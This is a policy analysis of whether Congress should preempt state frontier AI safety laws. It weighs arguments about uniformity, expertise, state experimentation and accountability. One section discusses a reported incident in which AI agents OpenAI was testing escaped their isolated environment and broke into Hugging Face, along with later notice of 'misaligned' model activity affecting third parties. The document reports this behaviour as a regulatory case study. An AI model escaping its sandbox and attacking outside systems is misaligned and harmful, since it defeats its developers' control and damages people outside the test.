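Whether states impose different duties depends on which laws one counts. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) reports that state lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills of all kinds in 2025 and enacted 131. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 enacted laws and found that 110 of them placed no mandate on private companies that build or deploy AI. Almost half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes. Of the 26 that did impose mandates, only California's TFAIA targeted frontier models.

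Hayden's memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), reached a similar result over a longer period. Only 33 of the 276 state AI laws he analyzed from 2023 to 2025 regulated developers or deployers specifically, and they came from 12 states. The number of bills introduced is even less informative, since CCIA's own table shows that Massachusetts lawmakers introduced 54 bills and enacted none.

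The three frontier laws are nearly identical, so a developer can write one framework for all of them. They are similar partly because state officials also dislike a patchwork. Thierer quotes New York Governor Kathy Hochul worrying in September 2025 about states having different rules, and Hochul later had the RAISE Act rewritten to match California's law.

Supporters of preemption can reply that Congress should act before serious conflicts appear. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie study of past technologies, found that the best time to preempt seems to be after conflicting laws have started to multiply but before they are entrenched. Food companies sought national rules on nutrition labels in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own. Congress wrote strict rules and let states enforce them but not change them.

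Audits are the most likely source of conflict. Writing in Lawfare in May 2025, Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned that developers might need different auditors in different states, each using different measures. They were criticizing an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which requires no audit in its final form. But Illinois will require one from 2028, and Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering mandatory audits too. If Utah chose different criteria from Illinois, developers could have to meet two sets of audit requirements.

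*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, the New York State Senate's reply to Frazier and Thierer, calls the cost of compliance trivial for trillion-dollar companies. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, answered a similar point on Keith's panel by saying that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most. He described state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. Those requirements conflict, but they don't involve frontier models, and the frontier laws reserve their heavier duties for large developers.

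CCIA's $600 billion estimate has two parts. The first is $39 billion in savings on federal contracts. CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on professional services over ten years. It assumes that preemption would raise AI use among those contractors by 20 percent, and that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 percent saving.

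The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA takes an estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. It then assumes that the Treasury will collect 17.3 percent of the additional GDP each year.

This second calculation treats the entire economic gain from AI as a result of preemption. Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, not of removing state laws, and companies would presumably keep using AI if those laws stayed. If preemption raised the gain by 20 percent, the figure CCIA assumes for contractors, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion and the total about $151 billion. In another version of the estimate, Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, put the total at up to $269 billion.

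Even a sound estimate of this kind would be weak evidence about the effects of frontier laws. An accounting firm that uses ChatGPT has no duties under the TFAIA, the RAISE Act or the AISMA, so these laws probably cause only a tiny share of any slowdown in adoption. CCIA also does not subtract from its estimate the harm that state laws might prevent.

Some differences between states may add safety. Illinois requires an audit that California and New York do not, and a federal ceiling without audits would remove it. Congress could avoid this loss by matching the strongest state protections, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC proposed on the panel. Even without a ceiling, states would then have little reason to add duties, and developers would get most of the benefit of a single standard. A ceiling would also assure developers that no state could later require more, but so far the frontier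 laws have given them little reason to value that assurance highly.

### Harm and cost that cross state lines

In June 2024, before any state had enacted a frontier law, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, argued that the federal government should regulate models themselves. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, gives the fullest version of the argument:

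1. A disaster caused by a frontier model could affect the whole country.
2. A state rule that changes or delays a model also affects the whole country, because the developer trains one model for everyone.
3. State legislators give too little weight to effects outside their state.
4. Therefore Congress should regulate how companies develop frontier models, and states should regulate how people use them.

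Few people dispute that a disaster could spread beyond one state. Frazier gives the example of a pathogen engineered with AI's help. State officials would have to deal with the consequences of a local disaster, such as an attack on one city's water supply, but they can run emergency services without controlling how developers train models. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, opposes broad preemption but still wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

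Frazier argues that state rules change the model for everyone. A farmer can build new pens for pigs whose meat will go to California, he says, but an AI developer cannot afford 50 training runs that each last months. The three frontier laws require developers to publish and report information and, in Illinois, to undergo audits, all of which a company can do without changing the training run. Frazier's argument would be a strong objection to a state law that told developers how to train, which these laws do not do.

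Future state laws could go further, even those that appear to cover only the use of AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* found that about three-quarters of the state bills it examined focus on uses of AI. But it warns that a fraud law could force developers to redesign their models by making them jointly liable for what their users do.

The claim that legislators neglect outsiders is harder to assess, because such neglect can lead to too little regulation as well as too much. California has about 12 percent of the U.S. population. If a rule's benefits and costs were spread evenly across the country, California's legislators would count 12 percent of each and reach the same answer as Congress. They are likely to reach the wrong answer only if California's share of the benefits differs from its share of the costs.

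Suppose a precaution costs developers $30 million a year and prevents an expected $100 million in harm nationwide. If all the developers were in California, its legislature would weigh the full $30 million against $12 million in benefits for Californians. It would reject the precaution, even though the country would gain a net $70 million. A federal floor would correct this by requiring the precaution nationwide.

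A stricter precaution might cost developers $150 million and prevent the same $100 million in harm. Illinois, with about 4 percent of the population and no developers in this example, would gain $4 million at no cost to itself. It would therefore adopt a rule that causes the country a net loss of $50 million, and only a federal ceiling could prevent this. The example leaves out costs that developers pass on to users in Illinois.

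Two state decisions loosely fit this pattern. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after the industry objected, and Illinois, where fewer developers are based, added the only audit requirement. But two decisions are weak evidence, and nobody has shown that the audits will cost more than they are worth. For now, the argument supports a federal minimum standard at least as well as it supports a federal limit on what states may require.

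Frazier goes further, claiming that federal inaction on a national problem does not entitle states to step in. But under the Constitution, states generally don't need Congress's permission to use their police power. His rule would also have left frontier developers with no binding safety law in 2026. The reply on the New York State Senate's site likewise says that the real alternative to state law is almost no lasting federal AI law.

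Thierer adds that state officials lack classified intelligence. They can receive an incident report or check that a framework covers ten topics without it, but they might need it to judge whether a model's safeguards would stop a foreign weapons program. That is a reason to give that job to a federal agency.

### Expertise

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, makes the case for building federal capacity, meaning the staff, skills and legal authority to regulate well. In slightly condensed form, Bullock argues:

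1. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, serious regulation may be necessary.
3. Only the federal government could carry out that regulation.
4. An agency cannot build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. Therefore the federal government should start building it now.

The conclusion holds even if the forecast has only a modest chance of being right. CAISI's proposed budget under GAAIA is $1 billion over ten years, which would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point.

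A more serious worry is that an agency built to regulate will regulate too much. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. They note that critics blame both the NRC and the FDA for slowing innovation more than safety justifies. In Bullock's favor, the government may intervene even without such an agency, as it did with the Fable 5 export order. Officials with better tests might have chosen a narrower restriction, or none.

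The federal government is also much less capable today than Bullock's argument suggests it could be. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer, and that CAISI is underfunded. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Bullock said it would be good for the United States to be able to do what Britain's AI Security Institute does. But states also struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and they have smaller budgets. Bullock thinks that Illinois's government at its best has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex regulation across state lines that the federal government has at its worst.

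In an emergency, officials could borrow engineers from AI companies instead of building a permanent staff. The engineers would know the models well, but some would be judging their own employer or its competitors, and many would need security clearances before they could see the relevant intelligence. They could supplement a permanent staff but would be a poor substitute for one.

The FDA's history suggests that a federal agency can become expert without Congress displacing state law. Congress expanded the FDA's powers gradually from the early twentieth century, but Fu and Phillips-Robins date the first express preemption clauses in this area to 1966 and 1976.

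The best argument that federal capacity justifies exclusive federal authority is that experts are scarce. If only 100 people in the country could evaluate tests for biological weapons risks, and ten states hired three each, the federal agency could recruit at most 70. States barely compete for these experts now, because only New York assigns a state agency to check compliance. A state could also use CAISI's findings instead of repeating its tests.

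Congress may still have to preempt state laws to win enough support for a capable federal agency. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, past federal rules were most likely to pass when industry feared a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one. Jung (2026), who supports federal oversight, also concludes in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will take a bipartisan bargain. Congress can therefore offer to preempt state laws in exchange for support for federal rules. Bullock (2025) warns in *AI Federalism* that banning state laws first and promising federal rules later would make the federal rules less likely.

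### States as laboratories

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Fiefia used the same image on the December panel, calling the states "laboratories of democracy". Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, argues that independent legislatures will think of ideas that a single regulator would miss. Their argument can be set out as follows:

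1. Nobody yet knows which rules for frontier models work best.
2. States can try different rules.
3. The results will show which rules work, at little risk to other states.
4. Congress can then adopt the best ones.
5. Therefore Congress should leave states free to experiment.

Bullock's history of electricity shows why it matters that lawmakers know little about a technology when it is new. When homes first got electric power in the 1880s, it could travel only a few miles, and cities regulated it. States began to take over in 1907. Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935, after long-distance transmission had created an interstate market and courts had struck down state attempts to regulate it. A legislator in 1890 could not have sensibly divided authority between the states and the federal government. Critics can answer that this process took 50 years, and that lawmakers might not have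 even five to deal with a dangerous model. That is a reason to adopt federal rules quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone already knows what all of them should be.

Defenders of state authority argue that states can try different rules, but they answer the uniformity argument by pointing out that the three frontier laws are nearly identical. This answer weakens their first argument, because nearly identical laws test little more than one approach. They can still rely on the remaining differences, such as Illinois's audits and New York's power to write rules. These differences are among the most valuable things to test, and they do not require a developer to write separate frameworks.

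A more damaging problem is that, unlike with mortgages, every state gets the same AI model, so an experiment in Illinois has no comparison group. Thierer argues that states stop working as laboratories once one or two large states in effect set the national standard. He cites a 1997 article by the law professor Dan Burk, who observed that a state wanting lighter internet regulation could not test it, because companies would follow the strictest rule anyway. The Civitas Institute objects that state experiments include residents of other states who never agreed to them.

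States can still test different procedures, because procedures leave records even if no disaster happens. New York's deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's. If a developer reports the same incident to both states, officials could compare the reports to see whether the earlier one contained mistakes or helped anyone respond sooner. They could also check whether Illinois's auditors find broken promises that California's attorney general missed, or whether New York's regulator gets more detail from a company whose framework is vague.

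Congress has already copied from state law. Bullock notes that some of GAAIA's transparency rules repeat those in California's TFAIA almost word for word. The TFAIA was five months old when the GAAIA draft appeared, and no enforcement case had tested it. California had shown that a legislature could pass such a law and that companies could comply, but not that the law reduced risk.

Frazier suggests that states could learn more from their own laws by adopting expiry dates, reviews of past results and frequent independent evaluations. Utah included a repeal date in its AI Policy Act, which requires some businesses to disclose that customers are dealing with AI. In 2025 the legislature extended that date to July 2027, according to MultiState.

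### Speed and lock-in

State legislators also object to waiting. Fiefia criticized the idea of a three-year freeze by telling the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026) defends the states on the ground that they are responding to harms that Congress has left alone. The full argument is:

1. AI models can develop new and dangerous abilities within months.
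2. States can pass laws sooner than Congress.
3. Congress may not revise a federal bargain after it stops being useful.
4. Therefore Congress should not bar states from acting for long.

A supporter of a federal law could accept that models change quickly but deny that the law must change with them, since a duty to publish a safety framework applies to next year's model as well as this year's. Bullock replies that today's duties were meant only as a foundation for stronger state laws, which a freeze would block.

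States have been faster than Congress so far. Three enacted frontier laws within ten months, while Congress enacted none. But their lead is smaller than the total number of state AI laws suggests. In the first half of 2026, Babwah Brennen found only Illinois close to enacting a full frontier law. Some legislatures also seldom meet. Utah's meets for 45 days a year, and Texas's holds a regular session only every second year. Even when a legislature votes quickly, the requirements it passes may not take effect until later, as with Illinois's audits.

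Congress can also move quickly to stop a state. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in 2016, and less than a month later President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a much weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins infer that Congress can wait until a state causes a problem. Their inference may be too optimistic for a more polarized Congress, but it weakens the case for barring state laws before anyone has proposed them.

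Early state rules can also cause lock-in. Bullock accepts that they can shape an industry in ways that are hard to undo, and he considers this a legitimate reason for early preemption. Colorado replaced its AI Act before enforcing it, which suggests that one state can correct a mistake quickly, but a mistake that 20 states had copied would take much longer to undo.

The usual answer to lock-in is an expiry date, or sunset. Bullock suggests that two years might be short enough for preemption of narrow categories of law, but three may be too long. When he wrote this in November 2025, ChatGPT had been available for less than three years.

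Which provisions expire matters as much as when they expire. GAAIA would end its main federal duties and the freeze at the same time, but Congress could instead let only the freeze expire. Developers would then face federal duties plus whatever the states added, so they would have a strong reason to seek renewal of the freeze, and Congress could demand stronger duties in return. If only the duties expired, developers would have a strong reason to hope that Congress did nothing.

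An agency can update federal duties through rulemaking without a new vote in Congress. The Commerce Department could, for example, raise the minimum standard for safety frameworks as models improve. But an administration that opposed regulation could leave old rules in place, and federal rules often arrive late, as CISA's incident-reporting rule did.

Sunsets and rulemaking work best together, because an agency can correct details through rulemaking, while a sunset makes Congress reconsider an agency that has done nothing. Hung (2026) discusses another possibility, conditional preemption with federal baselines and waivers. For instance, Congress could suspend state audit laws only after Commerce had licensed enough auditors, and restore them if the federal program stopped working.

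### Ceiling, floor or agency

The table shows what each argument would justify if its premises were true.

| Argument | Ceiling on state law | Federal floor | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | Yes, where state duties conflict | Partly: a strong floor leaves states less to add | Not by itself |
| Spillover | Yes, against state rules that cost the rest of the country more than they are worth | Yes, against states that ask too little | Yes, for work that needs classified information |
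| Expertise | No, except as a political trade | Not by itself | Yes |
| Experiment | No | Yes, once a rule has proved itself | Compatible with one |
| Speed and lock-in | At most a short one | Yes | Yes, if it can update the rules |

People who make the same argument do not always want the same law. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter from outside the tech companies, asks for temporary preemption while Congress writes a lasting framework. Schruers wants a consistent national standard but said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". According to Jung, Anthropic argued that preemption should be narrow and that courts should resolve doubts in favor of the states. Broadband Breakfast raised the question of whether CCIA would accept a federal floor that states could exceed before the December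 panel, and CCIA has not said.

Bullock expects an overwhelming majority of people concerned with AI safety to support or at least tolerate one-to-one preemption. He also accepts that frontier development is largely interstate commerce, which ideally the federal government would mainly regulate. EPIC and other critics of preemption put more weight on what states would lose. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the liberal Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) insists that any preemption come with enforceable federal protections. Hayden would accept carefully tailored preemption and favors a Senate proposal that lets states protect children and consumers more strictly.

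Dean Ball, who wrote the 2024 article with Rozenshtein, later proposed a different trade. Congress would require transparency from frontier developers and, for three years, preempt state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock praises Ball for naming the categories but thinks "mental health" is too broad. The trade would also exchange state laws on one set of problems for a federal law on another, so a parent worried about chatbots and a scientist worried about biological weapons could reasonably disagree about whether it was worth making.

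There is less disagreement about frontier models themselves. Frazier, Bullock and Fiefia all think the federal government should lead on catastrophic risk. But Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah's next session because he doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive law within a year.

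## What central and shared authority mean for accountability

The arguments for national and state authority are mostly about which government would write better rules, and less about who is accountable when the rules fail.

### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can include a fine or a ruined career, and someone other than the forum may impose them. A public auditor, for instance, can expose waste and leave the legislature to punish it.

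A developer that posts a safety framework on its website is transparent, but under this definition it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the framework and act on the answers. Good behavior alone does not meet the definition either. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, and a responsible company may have the virtue without being subject to the mechanism.

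Control means directing what someone does, often in advance, while accountability involves reviewing what they have already done. For example, a commerce secretary exercises control over a developer by halting its model, and is held accountable when later required to justify the order to a judge.

Two such relationships matter for frontier models. Developers answer to regulators, and regulators answer to legislatures, courts and voters. If regulators face no consequences for neglecting their work, developers may face none either.

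California shows how accountability can be weak for both AI companies and the officials who regulate them. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the state's frontier AI law, according to Mission Local. In February, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law, which OpenAI disputed. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. That silence may protect an investigation, but it leaves voters unable to judge whether the attorney general is enforcing the law.

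Legislators are better placed to judge than the public. According to the copy at Counsel Stack, the act lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the public cannot request them.

The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security would answer to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. Congress would receive an anonymized summary of incidents each year from 2028. Voters unhappy with the Under Secretary could respond only in presidential and congressional elections, which also involve many other issues. Forty-three states elect their attorney general separately, so voters there can judge state enforcement more directly, if they know enough about it.

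### Four arrangements

Congress could divide responsibility in several ways:

- Under exclusive federal authority, the Commerce Department would regulate frontier models and the states would have no part in it.
- Under a federal floor, as in Trahan's November outline, states could keep or pass stricter laws.
- Under a federal standard with state enforcement, as in the FRONTIER Act as introduced, state attorneys general could sue over federal rules that their legislatures could not raise.
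- Under a system of licensed private verifiers, independent verification organizations (IVOs) would check developers, and the government would rely mainly on their findings.

Congress could combine private verifiers with any of the others, and the FRONTIER Act does so.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

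No state law clearly required a report. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) is more cautious about all three state laws. Because the break-in injured nobody, it could count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer, and it would be hard to show that the break-in demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

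California's legislature created part of this gap. While considering the TFAIA, it narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the softening to industry pushback.

OpenAI did explain itself. It said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities, and it let researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate. But it limited them to events from June 26 through July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. OpenAI therefore chose who would investigate it and what they could examine, which falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense. The investigation that California's attorney general, Rob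 Bonta, later announced comes closer, because he can sue.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt. It is less clear when the 72-hour deadline would have started. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI's models had reached the internet by May 26 and that an internal team noticed. If the team learned that day and this was loss of control, which the bill does not define, the report would have been due on May 29, more than a month before the break-in. If the 72 hours began only with OpenAI's announcement, it would have been due on July 24.

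The GAAIA draft would have allowed 15 days, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes, so the report would have been due between June 10 and August 5.

The table applies the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and emergency powers to all four arrangements, as if they had been in force that spring.

| Arrangement | Who would hear, and by when | Who could order a halt | Who would review the order |
|---|---|---|---|
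| Exclusive federal authority | Commerce, between May 29 and July 24 | Commerce secretary | A hearing officer the secretary chooses; federal courts in Washington after a final order |
| Federal floor | Commerce, on the same dates; state offices only if their laws covered more than they do now | Commerce secretary; a state judge, if an attorney general sued | As above for the secretary; state appeals courts for the judge |
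| Federal standard with state enforcement | Commerce, on the same dates; then attorneys general who had opted in, with no fixed deadline | Commerce secretary; possibly a state judge under general law | As above |
| Licensed private verifiers | The IVO, once OpenAI told it or it asked for the records; Commerce within 72 hours if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, but not the IVO | As for exclusive federal authority |

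An early report could have made a difference, because a provisional order served on June 1 could have lasted until July 16, long enough to cover the break-in. The secretary could also have written a narrow order, since section 8 allows restrictions that depend on particular safeguards. For example, the order could have let OpenAI continue testing only if its usual protections against hacking were switched on.

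But on June 1 the secretary would have known only that some models had reached the internet. Officials might reasonably have doubted that this posed an imminent catastrophic risk and asked OpenAI for more information before stopping its work.

With state enforcement, an attorney general who had opted in could have sued OpenAI for missing a reporting deadline even if federal officials did nothing. If the deadline had been May 29 and OpenAI had reported on July 21, it could have owed about $53 million, at $1 million a day.

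An IVO could have investigated more fully than the researchers did. It would have had to assess OpenAI's monitoring and safeguards and disclose any material limits on its access. The Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment after the incident. But the bill does not require a developer to alert its IVO, so an IVO that didn't ask the right questions in May might have learned of the problem only in July.

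The bill also contains no duty to warn the victim. OpenAI said on September 25 that it had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, newspapers reported that the Commerce Department was among those affected. The department, which would receive OpenAI's reports under the FRONTIER Act, could therefore also have been a victim of its models.

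### Who can be captured

An industry captures a regulator when it gets it to serve the industry at the public's expense. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. A company's support for a strict law therefore doesn't show that the law serves the public. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but asked California to strengthen the TFAIA in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The break-in may have changed OpenAI's mind, but stricter rules could also burden its smaller rivals more.

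Exclusive federal authority would make capture easiest in one respect, because developers would have to win over only one department. Commerce already faces questions about its closeness to industry. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry followed criticism of how the department handled a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips. The investigation does not prove capture, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

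State regulators can be more lenient than federal ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) examined American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns rating on a fixed schedule. Because both applied the same rules to the same banks, differences in the ratings probably came from the supervisors. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. The states' leniency was associated with more bank failures and seemed to come partly from concern for the local economy. The study found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

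On this evidence, California might be lenient with developers that employ many Californians. But the lending study suggests that federal officials can also weaken protection when they displace state law. A federal floor guards against both problems better than exclusive authority does, because a developer would have to win over Commerce and every state with a stricter law. State enforcement of a federal standard gives less protection than a floor would, because if Commerce wrote a weak standard, state attorneys general could enforce only that.

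Private verifiers face a more direct conflict of interest, because their clients choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and some of their readings were checked independently. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

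The FRONTIER Act could copy this by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers. As introduced, it instead relies on licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly Government Accountability Office report on the IVO market. Assigning IVOs would probably help, but catching a dishonest one would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector can measure a factory's smoke again. Even honest experts may disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

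### Who can be blamed

Voters need to know who was responsible for a failure. Malhotra and Kuo (2008), in *Attributing Blame*, asked Americans to rank seven officials by their blame for the deaths and damage after Hurricane Katrina. People who were told the officials' parties tended to blame those from the opposing party. When people were told the officials' jobs, they relied more on who had been responsible for what. A clear division of responsibilities may therefore help voters assign blame even when several governments share the work.

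The response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard that can be. Governor Newsom's office answered criticism of his 2024 veto of SB 1047 by citing the TFAIA, which had not required a report. Representative Ro Khanna of California, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level", but Congress had not passed such a law. Both answers may be sincere, but neither official accepted blame for the gap in regulation.

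Responsibility for a failure is clearest under exclusive federal authority, because state officials could not have acted, so Commerce or Congress would be responsible. Under a federal floor, Congress could say that the states were free to do more, and state legislators could reply that they had trusted the federal minimum. Under shared enforcement, a state attorney general might be blamed for not stopping something that the federal standard allowed.

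Private verifiers add another party to blame when a model fails. The FRONTIER Act partly deals with this in its rules for revoking an IVO's license. An IVO could keep its license after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. That rule would encourage IVOs to put their warnings in writing. But because the act would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits, victims would usually have to rely on the Under Secretary to punish a careless IVO.

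### Who can act when another body fails

MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". The history of securities regulation partly supports his view. In 1996, Congress took over much of the states' power to approve securities sales but let states keep pursuing fraud. In 2002, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, used a state law to expose Wall Street analysts who publicly recommended shares they criticized in private. Federal regulators joined him, and ten firms agreed in 2003 to pay about $1.4 billion.

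Spitzer could act without federal permission because he had a state law to enforce. A federal floor would give state attorneys general the same independence. The FRONTIER Act would give them less, since a federal suit would put a state's case on hold. The hold would end only if a court dismissed the federal claims without deciding them. A weak federal settlement that resolved the same violations could therefore end the state's case too.

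A second enforcer does not always help. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting used a mathematical model to show that agencies may leave work to one another. Extra agencies were most useful when none shared the goals of the officials who created them. When one agency shared those goals, adding others could make the system less effective. State enforcement would therefore matter most under a commerce secretary who did not want to regulate.

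A state also needs information to act. The FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general receive incident reports and challenge excessive redactions in IVO reports, although the Under Secretary would decide those disputes. Federal officials can also lack information under current law. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict officials from sharing developers' assessments of internal risks, so a warning given to one state agency could fail to reach federal officials.

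States without much enforcement power can still work together. On September 4, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact could spread good practices, but it would not make companies accountable unless it named someone to judge violations.

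### Who can abuse the power

Giving a regulator more power over developers also gives it more power to threaten them. The Anthropic designation, which a federal judge found to be retaliation, shows the danger of concentrated federal power. Under exclusive federal authority, a developer that criticized the administration would need that administration's permission to keep operating after an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act's hearings and court review would reduce the risk of retaliation, but the Under Secretary would be a weak check because the secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before making the required findings but could ignore the advice.

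A federal floor spreads power among more officials, which leaves each state with less of it but gives more officials a chance to misuse it. An attorney general running for governor might sue an unpopular company for publicity, and a company facing several such suits might settle even if it had done nothing wrong. State enforcement of one federal standard limits such abuse better, because every attorney general would have to prove a violation of the same rules.

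An IVO could threaten a developer with a bad report to win more paid work, or misuse the confidential information it sees. The Under Secretary could pressure IVOs through their licenses, or burden a disfavored developer with repeated extra assessments. The bill limits extra assessments to stated purposes, such as checking earlier findings, but those purposes are broad.

### Voters in other states

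A Texan who uses ChatGPT is using a model whose developer must follow California's TFAIA, but cannot vote for the legislators who wrote that law. The usual reply is that Texas can seek a federal law. Texas has 38 of the 435 seats in the House and two senators, and Congress can override California's law without California's consent.

The objection is weaker against the present laws than it might seem. The TFAIA requires nothing of Texans, and the companies it binds can lobby in Sacramento, as the softening of the bill shows. Many of them are based in California. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a state ban on certain plastic milk containers. It called the presence of local businesses that the law would hurt "a powerful safeguard against legislative abuse". That safeguard is weaker in Illinois, where fewer developers are based. The objection would also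 have more force if Illinois delayed a model nationwide.

The reply also has a weakness, because California needed only its own legislature and governor to pass the TFAIA, but displacing it would take an act of Congress, which a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto could stop. As a result, a state law that most other states mildly dislike could last for years. Still, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ten-year moratorium, senators from nearly every state chose to leave state AI laws in place. The moratorium would have blocked far more than frontier laws, so the vote doesn't show that those states approve of California's rules.

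Exclusive federal authority would remove the objection, since every state would be represented in the Congress that wrote the law. Californians who wanted stricter rules could be outvoted, but they would still have been represented. A federal floor would leave the objection in place for any state law stricter than the floor. If states enforced a federal standard, an attorney general elected only by Illinoisans could bring a case that affected users everywhere, but the rules would come from a Congress that all states elect. Nobody elects an IVO, so voters in every state would depend on the Under Secretary to remove a bad one.
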